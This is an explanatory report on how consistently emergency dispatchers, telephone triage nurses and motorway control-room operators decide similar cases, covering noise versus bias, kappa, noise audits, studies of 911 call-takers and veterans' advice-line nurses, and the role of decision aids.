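# Inconsistent operator decisions in traffic and emergency control rooms, and whether decision aids reduce them

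## What dispatchers and control-room operators decide

Staff in emergency dispatch centres take calls for help from the public and send ambulances, police officers or fire crews. Staff in traffic control rooms watch roads through cameras and sensors, warn drivers with electronic signs, close lanes and send out patrols. In this report, "operator" means anyone who does this work, whether their title is call-taker, dispatcher or controller. Operators decide from a distance, with only partial information about the event, and often within a minute or two.

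Two competent operators can face similar incidents and decide differently. The difference is an inconsistency if the incidents should have been treated the same way, and public bodies regard it as a fault. One stated purpose of NHS England's *Ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2026) is to "reduce unwarranted variation" among the country's ambulance services. Cercola, Gatti and colleagues (2025) write in *Automating the loop in traffic incident management on highway* that operators on Italian motorways handle similar incidents differently because their experience and interpretation of events differ. This claim is background to a software project and is not based on measurement. The usual remedy is a decision aid, which is any tool that suggests or structures a decision but leaves a person to make it. An aid may make decisions more alike without improving them, and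 it may introduce errors of its own.

### A collision as the ambulance centre handles it

Suppose two cars collide in lanes 2 and 3 of a four-lane English motorway on a wet afternoon. A 78-year-old woman is still in the driver's seat of one car and says her chest hurts. Another motorist pulls up some way ahead and rings 999.

The call-taker knows only what this motorist can tell them. They first ask a few set questions to identify the most urgent cases, especially cardiac arrest, and then conduct a longer scripted interview. Under NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026), the response clock starts when the call-taker reaches a code for the case or when someone assigns a vehicle. If neither has happened, it starts 30 seconds after the call connects for the most urgent category and 240 seconds after for the others. On most calls, the operator therefore has up to four minutes to find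 out what is wrong before the clock starts. The longer limit dates from NHS England (2017), which recommended it and the early questions for all ambulance services.

Operators can already make different decisions at this point. One asks the motorist to walk back and look at the driver, while another thinks the walk too dangerous and settles for a second-hand account. In interviews for *Medical dispatchers' perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls* (Møller, Jensen and colleagues, 2021), eleven medical dispatchers in Copenhagen said that they got better information from patients than from bystanders, and that a caller's distance from the patient, distress and choice of words all affected their assessment. The nurses relied on their years in emergency departments, and the paramedics used their experience on ambulances to picture the scene. These interviews with eleven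 volunteers show where operators believe differences arise, but not how large the differences are.

The person taking the call then uses the answers to set a priority. In Copenhagen, the dispatcher sorts the complaint into one of 38 categories and picks one of five levels, from A (life-threatening) to E (advice only). English services use four main categories for cases that need a response at the scene. The standard response time for Category 2 is 18 minutes on average, while for Category 3 services aim for an hour. For the woman in the car, which of those two waits applies may depend on whether the call-taker hears "chest pain" or "sore from the seat belt".

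Dispatchers often have little information to base a decision on. *A predictive ambulance dispatch algorithm* (Ceklic, Tohira and colleagues, 2022) covers 11,971 vehicle crashes that ambulances attended in Perth, Australia, between 2014 and 2016. Almost a fifth carried a code for unknown status or for cases that no other code fitted, and about 8% of the crashes under that code turned out to need the fastest response.

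In England, staff may change a case's initial priority category until a vehicle arrives. A clinician may review the less urgent cases by telephone, as well as Category 2 cases that a national advisory group has approved for review. An approved Category 2 case can wait up to five minutes while a senior clinician decides whether it suits a call back, and up to ten more for the call itself. Under extreme pressure, NHS England raises these limits to ten and thirty minutes. Two clinicians might also disagree about whether to hold a case or let the ambulance go.

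Someone must also choose the vehicle. In Copenhagen, separate logistics staff do this, based on the medical decision; elsewhere one person may do both jobs. The dispatcher sees which crews are free and roughly how far away they are. One dispatcher sends the nearest ambulance, while another sends one from slightly farther away to avoid leaving a town without cover, or adds a second vehicle because a two-car crash probably involves more than one patient. On a motorway, the ambulance nearest on the map may be on the wrong side of the central barrier.

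### The same collision in the traffic control room

The regional control room may hear of the crash from the ambulance service, a roadside telephone, a patrol or sensors that detect a queue. Its operators dispatch traffic officers, set signs and signals, and liaise with the emergency services and recovery firms, according to *Our frontline services* by Highways England, the agency for major roads (now National Highways). Wickenden and Bridger (2017) set out the order of work in *Smart Motorways (all lane running and hard shoulder running) Initial Incident Response*, a national agreement between the agency and the emergency services for motorways where traffic uses the hard shoulder all or part of the time.

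The operator first has to locate the crash. If they cannot quickly verify the location, the agreement calls for a 50 mph limit along the whole stretch between two junctions, with a warning on the signs. The operator then searches with the cameras. The agreement does not define "quickly", so one operator may slow several miles of traffic at once while another spends a further minute on the cameras. Until someone establishes the exact location, two neighbouring ambulance services may both send crews. The term "lane 1" can also mislead, because responders and the control room may count lanes differently where the hard shoulder opens only at busy times.

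Next the operator closes a lane so that the ambulance can get through. In the typical sequence Highways England shows drivers, signs lower the speed limit from 60 to 50 to 40 mph before a red X marks the closed lane. The agreement prescribes lane 1 as the access lane for a crash in lanes 1 and 2, and the outermost lane for a crash in lanes 3 and 4. For a crash in lanes 2 and 3, as here, lane 1 is only the "first preference", so an operator who sees on camera that it is full of stopped lorries has a reason to choose lane 4. The operator also decides whether to extend the closure back to the previous junction or, where necessary, beyond it.

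If traffic behind the crash is at a standstill, emergency vehicles may have to join at the next junction and drive back against the normal direction. The agreement requires a commander at the scene to make sure that nothing can pass, and the control room to establish whether any vehicles remain between the scene and the access point. In extreme circumstances, such as a known risk to life, the emergency services may go in before both requirements are met, based on their own assessment of the danger. What the operator sees on the cameras then directly affects the crew's safety, and the operator may have very little time to look.

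Police, traffic officers and a recovery truck follow. Officers at the scene make their own risk assessment. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, lists factors for them to consider, such as the lane, a bend in the road and the speed of passing traffic. One control-room operator may order recovery on seeing two wrecked cars, while another may wait for an officer to say what equipment the job needs. Finally, someone must judge whether the lanes are safe to reopen, either all together or one by one.

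Atkins' *Task 474 Incident Timeline Mapping Phase 1* (2018), an engineering consultancy's analysis of English incident records, put the average lane closure after a motorway collision in 2017 at 51 minutes, against a target of clearing each incident within 60. Collisions that missed the target averaged 129 minutes. The consultancy estimated that control-room operators accounted for about 4% of the problems that held incidents up, and recovery firms for nearly half. But operators accounted for almost all of the problems in detection and verification, when an early misjudgement can send everyone else to the wrong place. More consistent control-room decisions could therefore matter for safety and access while barely changing the average closure time.

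### Over-triage and under-triage

Triage means sorting cases by urgency. Over-triage gives a case a higher priority than it turns out to need, and under-triage gives it a lower one. If the woman in the car is bleeding internally and gets Category 3, she waits for care she needs now. If she is only bruised and gets an ambulance with lights and sirens, that crew is unavailable to somebody else, and the fast drive adds a risk of another crash.

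Figures for the two errors depend heavily on the denominator. Nilsbakken, Wisborg and colleagues (2025), in *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway*, matched injured patients in a national registry to the priority that the Oslo dispatch centre had given them in 2019 and 2020. Leaving out moderate injuries, they counted:

| | High priority | Low priority |
|---|---|---|
| Severe injury | 872 | 156 |
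| Minor injury | 1,441 | 175 |

Calculated along the rows, under-triage is 15% (156 of 1,028 severe injuries) and over-triage is 89% (1,441 of 1,616 minor ones). Ceklic and colleagues calculate the rates down the columns instead, with over-triage as the share of high-priority cases that did not need that priority and under-triage as the share of low-priority cases that needed a higher one. Their definition gives 62% over-triage and 47% under-triage for the same Oslo patients. *A classification model for the telephonic triage of low acuity abdominal complaints* (2026) cites over-triage rates from 23.4% to 78% in earlier studies, but that range means little unless we know what each study divided by. The 89% also does not describe minor injuries in general, because the Oslo registry consists largely of patients for whom a hospital called out its trauma team.

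Reducing either over-triage or under-triage usually increases the other. In Perth, Ceklic and colleagues built decision trees from dispatch codes and details that a bystander could report, such as an open airbag or a trapped passenger. One tree had 36% over-triage and 14.1% under-triage, while the tree they preferred had 84.8% and 2.7%. Using lights and sirens for every crash would have given 85.2% over-triage and no under-triage. Since about 15% of the crashes needed lights and sirens, these rates imply that the first tree would assign them to roughly 1 crash in 70 and the preferred tree to about 97 in 100. None of the trees met a benchmark from American surgeons of at most 5% under-triage with 25 to 35% over-triage. That benchmark was designed for hospital trauma teams, which know far more about the patient than a call-taker does.

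Researchers also disagree about whether over-triage is always a mistake. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta and colleagues, 2025) compared dispatch priorities with what paramedics later found, and reported over-triage above 90% for calls about falls and back pain. *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* (Scott, Clawson and colleagues, 2025) replied that the study had merged three different levels into one "urgent" group, and that a patient who appears at risk by telephone may prove stable once a paramedic examines them. Scott, Clawson and colleagues speak for the organisation that maintains the protocol, so they have a stake in the answer. Their second point still holds, because the call-taker could not have known what the paramedic found.

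### Inconsistency, error and justified difference

Two call-takers are inconsistent if, given the same answers, one puts the woman in Category 2 and the other puts her in Category 3, whatever her injuries turn out to be. A decision is an error if it doesn't match what she needed. Call-takers can therefore be consistent and still make an error, for example if both choose Category 3 when she is bleeding and needs a faster response.

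Written rules can produce this kind of agreement. In Oslo, severely injured women had 81% higher odds of a low priority than men with comparable injuries, and patients over 66 had higher odds than younger adults. Nilsbakken and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the national criteria that all the operators use. If they are right, operators who followed the criteria more closely would make the same mistake more consistently. That would be bias, an average error in one direction, rather than noise, the scatter of judgements about the same case. The study did not compare operators with one another, so it does not show how much noise there also was.

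Other differences have good reasons. The second of two identical patients may wait longer because no ambulance is free. A crew may drive past the nearest hospital to reach one with the right specialists, which NHS England expressly accepts. A frequent caller may have a care plan that sets a different category, or a service may respond to one type of call at a higher level after a coroner's ruling. Dispatch records that omit these circumstances will make sensible operators look erratic. In a fair comparison, operators have the same case, resources and information when they decide.

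### Kinds of decision aid

A scripted protocol gives the operator questions to read out and turns the answers into a code. In the Medical Priority Dispatch System, which Perth uses, software assigns the code as soon as the questions end. The Copenhagen tool is less strict. It supports the dispatcher's questioning and then suggests a response. In traffic control, a predefined response plan has a similar role, listing the actions for a given place, hour and severity. Scripted protocols and response plans are both rule-based aids, because people wrote the questions and recommendations beforehand.

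A risk score is a number from a statistical model that predicts how badly a case will turn out. A live alert interrupts the operator while the event is under way, for instance when sensors detect a queue or when software analysing a call detects signs of cardiac arrest. An optimiser searches the possible actions for the one that minimises a loss, usually of time. Cercola and colleagues built one from thousands of past motorway incidents and added a penalty for actions that operators had rarely taken. They also tried using a language model, a program that generates text, both to translate between operator and optimiser and to make the recommendations itself.

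Decision aids can support any stage of an operator's work. The Federal Highway Administration's *Decision Support for Traffic Management Systems* (2021), a review of practice in the United States, divides traffic decisions into monitoring, predicting, proposing plans, and selecting and executing one. The agency's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program* describes an arrangement in which software recommends a plan and operators review and approve it. The 2021 review lists more consistent decisions as a possible benefit for agencies, but warns that people who rely too much on such tools may discount their own experience.

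### Why air traffic control comes in

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a set minimum distance apart by giving pilots instructions over the radio. They work continuously, while dispatchers work call by call. They rely on radar positions and flight plans rather than a frightened caller's account, and pilots are professionals who expect instructions. A conflict between two aircraft often has several safe solutions. One controller might turn the first aircraft, while another might have the second climb. The difference may be harmless or affect only delay and fuel use.

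Air traffic control is useful to study because its simulators can show identical traffic to many controllers, or to the same controller some weeks later, and record every instruction. Real motorway collisions don't allow this comparison because each happens once, usually with one operator in charge of each decision. Air traffic controllers have also worked with automatic conflict warnings for decades, so their habits are evidence of how people treat a machine's advice. They are much weaker evidence of how a call-taker gets the facts from a motorist at the roadside.

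## How inconsistency is defined and measured

Much of the vocabulary for inconsistent judgement comes from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In an excerpt, *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, they compare judgements to a team's shots at a target, which bias shifts to one side and noise scatters.

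Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial for cancer radiotherapists, condense the book's arithmetic into two equations:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the judgements and the right answer. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures their spread. Level noise comes from operators who are more or less cautious than their colleagues across all calls. Pattern noise comes from operators who react differently to particular calls, such as one who takes falls more seriously than colleagues do but chest pain less so. Occasion noise, the effect of passing conditions such as fatigue or time pressure, counts as part of pattern noise.

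### A worked example

Suppose three operators each rate the same three calls from 1 (least urgent) to 5 (most urgent). The numbers are invented.

| | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Operator's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Operator B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Operator C | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Average for the call | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

On call 1, the ratings lie 1, 0 and 1 points from their average, so their variance (the average squared distance) is 2/3. The variance is also 2/3 on call 2, and it is 2 on call 3. The average variance over the three calls is 10/9, and this is noise².

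Level noise is the variance of the operators' own averages, which are 4, 2 and 3 around an overall average of 3. That variance is 6/9, and the remaining 4/9 is pattern noise. Calculating pattern noise directly gives the same figure. Operator A always rates one point above the call's average and so adds none. B averages one point below the group, which would predict ratings of 1, 2 and 3, but B gives 2 every time. C's average matches the group's, but C rates call 1 a point lower than predicted and call 3 a point higher. B and C therefore each deviate by one point on two calls, and the mean of the squared deviations over all nine ratings is 4/9.

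The table cannot show how much of this is occasion noise. B may always rate calls like the third one as a 2, or may have missed something the caller said this time. Researchers would need B to judge the same call again to tell which is true. Occasion noise can also look like level noise, because an exhausted operator might rate all three calls too low.

Calculating bias requires knowing the right answers, which none of these calculations needed. If the right priorities were 2, 3 and 4, the group has no bias and its mean squared error is 10/9. If they were 3, 4 and 5, the group rates every call one point too low on average, and the mean squared error is 1 + 10/9 = 19/9. In this second case, Operator A, who looked like the outlier, was right every time, and a rule that made everyone answer 2 on every call would remove all the noise but raise the mean squared error to 42/9.

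The equation also penalises ratings one step too high and one step too low equally. A centre that considers a missed cardiac arrest worse than an unnecessary ambulance journey would want to weight the two errors differently.

In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman said he suspected that noise is a worse source of error than bias in many situations. Error rates alone rarely show which is larger. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* describes a study in which callers posed as patients and rang 17 out-of-hours medical centres in the Netherlands. Staff underestimated the urgency in 41% of calls and overestimated it in 1%. If every mistake was one step on the scale, the average error was −0.40 and the mean squared error was 0.42. Bias, measured as the square of the average error, accounts for 0.16 of that, and scatter accounts for the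 other 0.26. Some of the scatter may be noise between staff, and some may arise because nearly everyone got certain cases right and others wrong. Separating the two requires comparing the answers that different staff gave to the same case.

### Giving many operators the same cases

A noise audit measures inconsistency directly by having many operators judge the same cases independently and measuring how much their answers vary. In *An audit of paediatric fever in NHS Direct*, Lambell, Cooper and colleagues (2003) put three descriptions of a feverish child to 100 nurses on England's telephone health line, all of whom used decision-support software. For one child, 80% of the nurses recommended care at home only, and for another, 88% recommended urgent care. For the remaining child, 51% recommended a routine visit to a family doctor, so two nurses picked at random would agree at most about half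 the time. Averaging the three cases would have hidden that the nurses disagreed most about this child.

An audit's realism depends on how it presents the cases. Written cases give every operator the same facts, so they miss any inconsistency in the questions operators would have asked. O'Cathain, Webber and colleagues (2003), in *NHS Direct*, partly avoided this problem by having a researcher play the caller face to face. They built 119 scenarios from real calls to ambulance services, all of which had received the lowest priority. In one, the caller was a young woman whose throat had swollen after a wasp sting. If a nurse asked something the notes didn't cover, the researcher made up an answer and gave the same one to any other nurse who asked. All four nurses in the study still said they could not probe enough. Recorded calls preserve the caller's tone and the background noise but fix the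 questions. In a simulator with actors, operators can ask what they like, but an actor may play the same call slightly differently each time.

Measuring occasion noise requires testing the same operators twice. Air traffic control simulators suit this well, since no actor has to play a caller. Operators may remember their answers after a week, but after a year they may have learned to give better ones. In *Triage for out-of-hours primary care calls* (Brasseur, Servotte and colleagues, 2019), ten Belgian nurses handled 130 acted calls just after training on a new protocol, and again three to six months later. The share of calls they assigned to the correct level rose from 93.4% to 98.5%. Counting all the changed answers as occasion noise would mistake learning for inconsistency. The nurses may also have recognised some of the calls.

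### Kappa

Two operators who sort calls into high and low priority will agree on some of them by luck. Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would match if each kept their own proportions of high and low ratings but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here are two invented sets of 100 calls:

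| | Mixed calls | Mostly minor calls |
|---|---|---|
| Both operators say high | 40 | 2 |
| Both say low | 40 | 78 |
| Only one says high | 20 (10 each) | 20 (10 each) |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

With the mixed calls, each operator rates half as high priority. They would both say "high" on a quarter of the calls by chance and both say "low" on another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. With the mostly minor calls, each operator rates only 12% as high priority. Two people who say "low" that often will agree on most calls by chance, so kappa falls to 0.05 even though they still agree on 80 calls.

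It is therefore risky to compare kappas from studies with different mixes of calls. The low kappa is still somewhat informative, though. In the set of mostly minor calls, at least one operator rated 22 calls as high priority, but both operators did so for only two of them. A manager worried about rare, serious calls would learn more from those counts than from the 80% agreement or the kappa of 0.05.

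When a scale has more than two levels, researchers must also choose whether to give partial credit for near misses. *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)* reports a kappa of 0.63 for senior and junior hospital nurses in Saudi Arabia when only exact matches counted, and a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit, of 0.77 for the same ratings. *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care* explains that researchers use kappa both for agreement between different people (inter-rater agreement) and for one person's agreement with their own earlier answers (intra-rater agreement). Only intra-rater agreement is directly relevant to occasion noise.

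### Agreement found in telephone triage

Vicovaro, Mignemi and colleagues (2025), in *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses’ thresholds*, carried out what amounts to a noise audit of ambulance dispatch in Venice, using recorded emergency calls. For *Telephone triage by nurses in primary care out-of-hours services in Norway* (2011), nurses from seven clinics rated written cases, and some of them rated the cases again three months later. The coefficients from these two studies and from O'Cathain and colleagues are:

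| Study | Who judged what | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| O'Cathain and colleagues | 4 nurses, each with different software; 119 minor ambulance calls | 0.375 between nurses |
| Vicovaro and colleagues | 21 dispatch nurses; 15 recorded calls | 0.47 between nurses, 0.61 with experts (both adjusted) |
| *Telephone triage by nurses in primary care out-of-hours services in Norway* | 18 nurses; 20 written cases, judged twice | 0.61 within the same nurse |

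O'Cathain and colleagues describe their figure as "fair", and cite an earlier kappa of 0.11 for inexperienced nurses who used software to triage calls about children. Depending on the nurse, 22% to 44% of the same patients would have gone to an emergency department, and 9% to 29% would have looked after themselves at home. But only one nurse, rather than several, used each software system, so the study cannot show whether the nurses or the software caused the differences.

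The Venice study separates level noise from other disagreement. In its model, a nurse judges how serious a call is on a scale from 0 to 1, and sends an ambulance with lights and sirens if that judgement exceeds a personal threshold. Two nurses who both rate a call 0.6 will send different responses if their thresholds are 0.3 and 0.7. Vicovaro and colleagues estimated each nurse's threshold, then calculated kappa as if every threshold were 0.5. The kappa of 0.47 therefore mostly reflects pattern and occasion noise.

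The adjustment makes a large difference for some nurses. One nurse's agreement with the experts was 0.73 with it and 0.35 without it. This nurse judged severity much as the experts did but wanted more evidence before sending an urgent response, and so needed a different threshold rather than more teaching about symptoms. Five other nurses had thresholds close to 0.5 but agreed poorly with the experts about which calls were serious. The method may somewhat overstate every nurse's agreement, because it estimates each nurse's judgments by starting from the experts' ratings, which pulls the estimates towards those ratings.

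The average threshold was 0.53, so the group showed little overall bias despite the disagreement within it. Nurses with higher thresholds had also given more low-priority codes to real callers in 2019 (rank correlation 0.58). The differences between nurses are therefore unlikely to reflect only tiredness on the day of the test, although they took it either before or after a shift. The 21 nurses were volunteers from one centre, and the researchers do not treat them as representative of Italy.

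The Norwegian nurses matched their own earlier answers with a kappa of only 0.61, which suggests that they would probably not match one another much better on the same cases. Nurses who worked closer to full time were more consistent with themselves, but years of experience made no difference. Both findings are tentative because the study included only 18 nurses.

### Intra-cluster correlation

An intra-cluster correlation is the share of variance that lies between groups, or clusters, rather than within them. A high value means that raters agree if each cluster is all the ratings of one patient, but it means that operators differ if each cluster is all the decisions of one operator.

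The nine ratings by operators A, B and C have a total variance of 16/9. Differences between calls account for 6/9, differences between operators' averages for another 6/9, and pattern noise for 4/9. Ignoring small-sample corrections, the correlation is about 0.38 whether it is calculated for calls or for operators. This value indicates poor agreement about calls but a very large operator effect.

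In *A reliability study of the rapid emergency triage and treatment system*, 31 nurses triaged 20 written cases of sick children. Differences between patients made up 0.627 of a total variance of 0.769, an intra-cluster correlation of 0.82. Differences between the nurses' averages, or level noise, made up 0.002, and the remaining variance was 0.139. Level noise was thus under 2% of the disagreement, and a manager who compared only the nurses' averages would have concluded that they were all alike. Most of the disagreement was about particular patients. Because each nurse rated each case once, the figures do not separate pattern noise from occasion noise.

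In ordinary dispatch records, each call has one operator, so calls can be clustered only by operator. The correlation then measures level noise but misses pattern noise, which cannot be separated from the differences between calls. The correlation can also be small even when a caller's chance of a high priority depends heavily on who answers. If half the operators give high priority to 30% of their calls and the other half to 50%, the variance between operators is 0.01 and the total variance is 0.24, so the correlation is only 0.04.

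### Real calls in near-random order

Call records allow a fair comparison of operators where the telephone system passes each new call to the next free person, so that nobody chooses who gets which call. Over thousands of calls, operators on the same shift should receive much the same mix, so lasting differences in their decisions must come largely from the operators themselves. Gillooly's study of American 911 call-takers relies on this logic, as does research on Swedish telephone nurses. The main advantage of this method is that it uses real decisions, made by operators who are not performing for a researcher.

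Comparing operators fails if they receive different kinds of calls, for example because a centre routes calls by language or a supervisor takes over the difficult ones. Night calls also differ from day calls, so the analyst has to compare operators who worked the same hours. Adjusting for the type of complaint may hide some of the inconsistency, because the operator usually chose that code. It is safe to adjust only for facts that were settled before the operator answered, such as the time of the call.

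Chance also produces differences between operators' rates. If every operator had the same underlying rate of 40% high priority and took 400 calls, their observed rates would still have a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. Some would appear five points more cautious than the average by chance. The analyst has to subtract this expected chance variation before calling the rest level noise.

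Two operators with identical rates may have picked out quite different calls, so equal averages do not rule out pattern noise. The rates also do not show whether the cautious operator or the relaxed one was right. To judge that, the analyst needs to know what happened to the callers. The near-random order makes these outcomes easier to compare because each operator's callers were similar to begin with. The method is less suited to motorway control rooms if each operator watches a fixed stretch of road, since one stretch may have worse crashes than another.

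### Why agreement is not accuracy

For one of the Venice recordings, 71% of the nurses would have sent an urgent response, after the adjustment for thresholds, so most of them agreed with one another but not with the experts. The experts' own decision was close, as they had rated the call 5 out of 10, just below the cut-off. In another recording, an 82-year-old woman with heart disease reported an irregular heartbeat in a clear, loud voice. The experts rated the call 8, but a third of the nurses would have given it a low priority.

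High accuracy guarantees agreement, but at lower accuracy agreement can be high or low. In the second round of the Belgian study, the nurses matched the reference answer on 98.5% of calls, so two average nurses could have disagreed on at most 3%. In *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*, 53 Swedish dispatchers each took up to 26 acted calls and assigned the correct priority to 55% of calls under one protocol and 48% under the other. Those percentages would be the same whether the dispatchers all made the same mistakes or each made different ones.

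Studies that compare operators with ambulance crews have the same limitation. *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* covers 6,416 ambulance dispatches around Tampere, Finland, and calls the match between the dispatcher's priority and the crew's "consistency". *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* makes a similar comparison for 25,025 Swedish calls and calls the result accuracy. Accuracy is the better word, because no second dispatcher judged the same call in either study.

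If ten calls sound identical and crews find that three are urgent, dispatchers who all give every call a high priority are perfectly consistent but agree with the crews on three calls. Dispatchers who toss a coin for each call are as inconsistent as possible but agree with the crews on about five.

The reference standard can be noisy too. Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *Limited reliability of experts' assessment of telephone triage in primary care patients*, played 135 recorded calls about chest discomfort to 15 experts without telling them the outcomes. In 15 of the calls, triage had missed a heart attack or a closely related condition. The experts detected 86% of these, but they also suspected heart trouble in about half of the other callers. Their ratings of how safely the original staff had handled each call agreed poorly, with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.16. A study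 that scores operators against one such expert will count some of the expert's noise as operator error. Using two experts helps, but a high correlation between them is only weak evidence that they give the same ratings. The two experts in Venice had a rank correlation of 0.87, which would have been just as high if one of them had rated every call two points above the other.

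## Differences between operators given similar cases

The clearest evidence that it matters who answers a call comes from an emergency call centre in southeast Michigan. Gillooly (2022), in *Lights and Sirens*, studied 20,764 calls there about mental health crises and public assaults. Call-takers differed in how often they gave the same types of call a high priority, and the priority they chose affected how police classified the incident on arrival.

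Gillooly, who had worked at the centre, explains its codes in an early draft of the article. Call-takers choose from 144 codes, each with a fixed priority from 0 to 7, and Gillooly counts 6 and 7 as high. A call about a distressed relative may fit "suicidal subject" (6), "welfare check" (5) or "emotionally disturbed person" (4). Police go to a suicidal subject as quickly as possible, leaving a less urgent job if necessary, but a welfare check can wait in the queue.

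Each new call goes to whichever call-taker is free. The draft covers 35 call-takers and 46,333 calls from 2015 and 2016, and compares calls from the same neighbourhood, month and shift. The call-taker who used high priority most did so 30 percentage points more often than the one who used it least. If the calls were evenly spread, each person took about 1,300, and chance alone would put the extremes at most about 6 points apart. Most of the gap is therefore probably level noise, meaning real differences in how readily call-takers use high priority. Only 12 of the 35 differed significantly from the average.

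### What the code does to the officer's report

Gillooly used the call-taker as an instrumental variable, something that changes the code but has no other connection with what officers report. Simply comparing calls coded high with calls coded low would not show the effect of the code, because calls coded high are usually more dangerous to begin with.

Suppose two call-takers each handle 500 similar calls. One codes 200 of them as high priority and the other codes 150, so about 50 calls got a high code only because of who answered. Officers at the scene then code 80 of the first call-taker's incidents as high priority and 59 of the second's. If the calls really were alike, the 50 extra high codes in the call centre led to 21 extra high codes at the scene, or 42% as many.

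Gillooly's estimate is also about 42 percentage points, according to a summary by the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation. It applies only to calls whose priority depends on who answers, so it does not reflect calls such as confirmed shootings, which every operator gives a high priority.

The summary also says that officers were six times more likely to give a high code to mental health calls from "alarmist" call-takers than to those from other staff, and twice as likely for assaults. These figures probably describe the effect of the high code, so they are a poor measure of how much two colleagues differ. Gillooly's abstract gives an overall figure of about three times, and applies it to calls that got a high code because of who answered. In the invented example, each extra high code had an effect of 42 points, but officers gave high codes to the more alarmist call-taker's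 incidents only 1.4 times as often (80 against 59).

### The assumptions behind the estimate

Comparing call-takers fairly requires that they receive similar calls. Senior staff at the centre can choose their shifts, and a call-taker who prefers nights will hear about more fights. Gillooly found that the caller's problem, the season, the neighbourhood and the police agency did not predict how alarmist the call-taker was. In the draft, adjusting for shift, month and neighbourhood hardly changed the differences between call-takers, which also suggests that calls reached them roughly at random.

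The estimate also assumes that the call-taker affects the officer only through the code. The draft argues that this is likely, because the two never speak and the officer learns only what the call-taker types and a dispatcher passes on. But call-takers type notes as well as codes. If alarmist call-takers also write more alarming notes, part of the 42 points comes from the notes. The person who answers would still affect the officer's report, but a rule that standardised the codes would have less effect than the estimate suggests.

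Finally, the usual version of the method assumes that call-takers differ only in how cautious they are, so someone who uses high priority more often than a colleague would never give low priority to a call the colleague would code high. Pattern noise breaks this assumption, for example if one call-taker worries more than a colleague about fights but less about talk of suicide. Suzuki (2024), in *Essays in Microeconomics*, explains that a looser condition is enough. For any given call, the staff who would code it high must, on average, use high codes at least as often as the staff who would not. In research Suzuki cites on the US Supreme Court, where several judges decide each case, the strict assumption failed in 50% of cases and the looser one in 4%.

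Even if all three assumptions hold, the reason for the effect is unclear. Gillooly thinks that a high code primes officers to expect danger and interpret what they see accordingly. Officers who hurry to a high-code call may also arrive while a fight is still going on, and some may leave the original code in place. Only the first explanation would mean that officers misjudge the scene. The study did not test whether a high code leads to more arrests or more use of force.

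The Council on Criminal Justice suggests telling alarmist call-takers that they use high priority more than their peers do. This might reduce level noise (differences between call-takers' average ratings), but it would improve decisions only if the average call-taker is closer to the right answer than the alarmist ones are. Gillooly's data cannot show whether this is true, because the call-taker's code partly determines the officer's.

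### Nurses on American advice lines

Suzuki used the same approach with about 320,000 calls to telephone advice lines for US military veterans, answered by 248 nurses at 28 call centres. On average, the nurses recommended an emergency department in 29% of calls. After adjusting for the centre and month, a nurse near the top of the range (the 95th percentile) recommended it 25.5 percentage points more often than one near the bottom (the 5th). Chance widens this gap a little, because some nurses took just over 100 calls in a year. The nurses differed this much even though they all used the same decision-support software.

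Patients' behaviour also differed between nurses. Moving a call from a nurse whose patients seldom went to an emergency department to one whose patients often did (again the 5th and 95th percentiles) raised the chance of a visit within three days by 10.5 percentage points, against an average of 19.4%. Patients who went because of the nurse they happened to get were about 5 percentage points more likely to be admitted to hospital. Suzuki found no detectable effect on deaths, so the study does not support the idea that the more cautious nurses were saving lives. However, this result concerns patients in the middle range of severity, because the sickest would have gone to hospital whichever nurse answered.

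Some of the nurses' influence came from how they talked to patients. Average call length differed by about nine minutes between nurses at the 5th and 95th percentiles, and patients were more likely to seek emergency care after speaking to a nurse who both recommended it often and tended to have longer calls. This is a reason to doubt that the Michigan call-takers influenced officers through the code alone.

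Suzuki began with 72 call centres and kept the 28 where patients' ages were similar across nurses. Excluding the other 44 makes the comparison fairer, but the need to do so also shows that analysts can't assume a queue assigns patients to nurses almost at random.

Differences in caution were smaller among the ambulance dispatch nurses in Venice. Most of them gave a low-priority code to between 40% and 60% of their real calls in 2019. In the recorded-call test, Vicovaro and colleagues judged only four of the 21 nurses to be clearly too cautious or not cautious enough. Disagreement about particular calls was the larger problem. Leaving out the three nurses who agreed least with the experts raised the average kappa between nurses from 0.47 to 0.55, so those three explain some of the pattern noise but not most of it.

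### Differences that call-takers share

The Michigan draft also found that call-takers differed less on calls from neighbourhoods that their training had singled out as trouble spots. These were mostly areas with many Black or low-income residents. Gillooly classed 53 of the county's 236 small census areas as "perceived problem areas" on this basis. The gap between the most and least alarmist call-takers was 14 points for calls from these areas and 38 points elsewhere.

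One explanation is that the staff had learned to expect danger in the same places. If so, they were more consistent partly because they shared a stereotype, which could also have biased their decisions. The draft does not establish that the high codes were wrong, and violent crime was more common in many of these areas.

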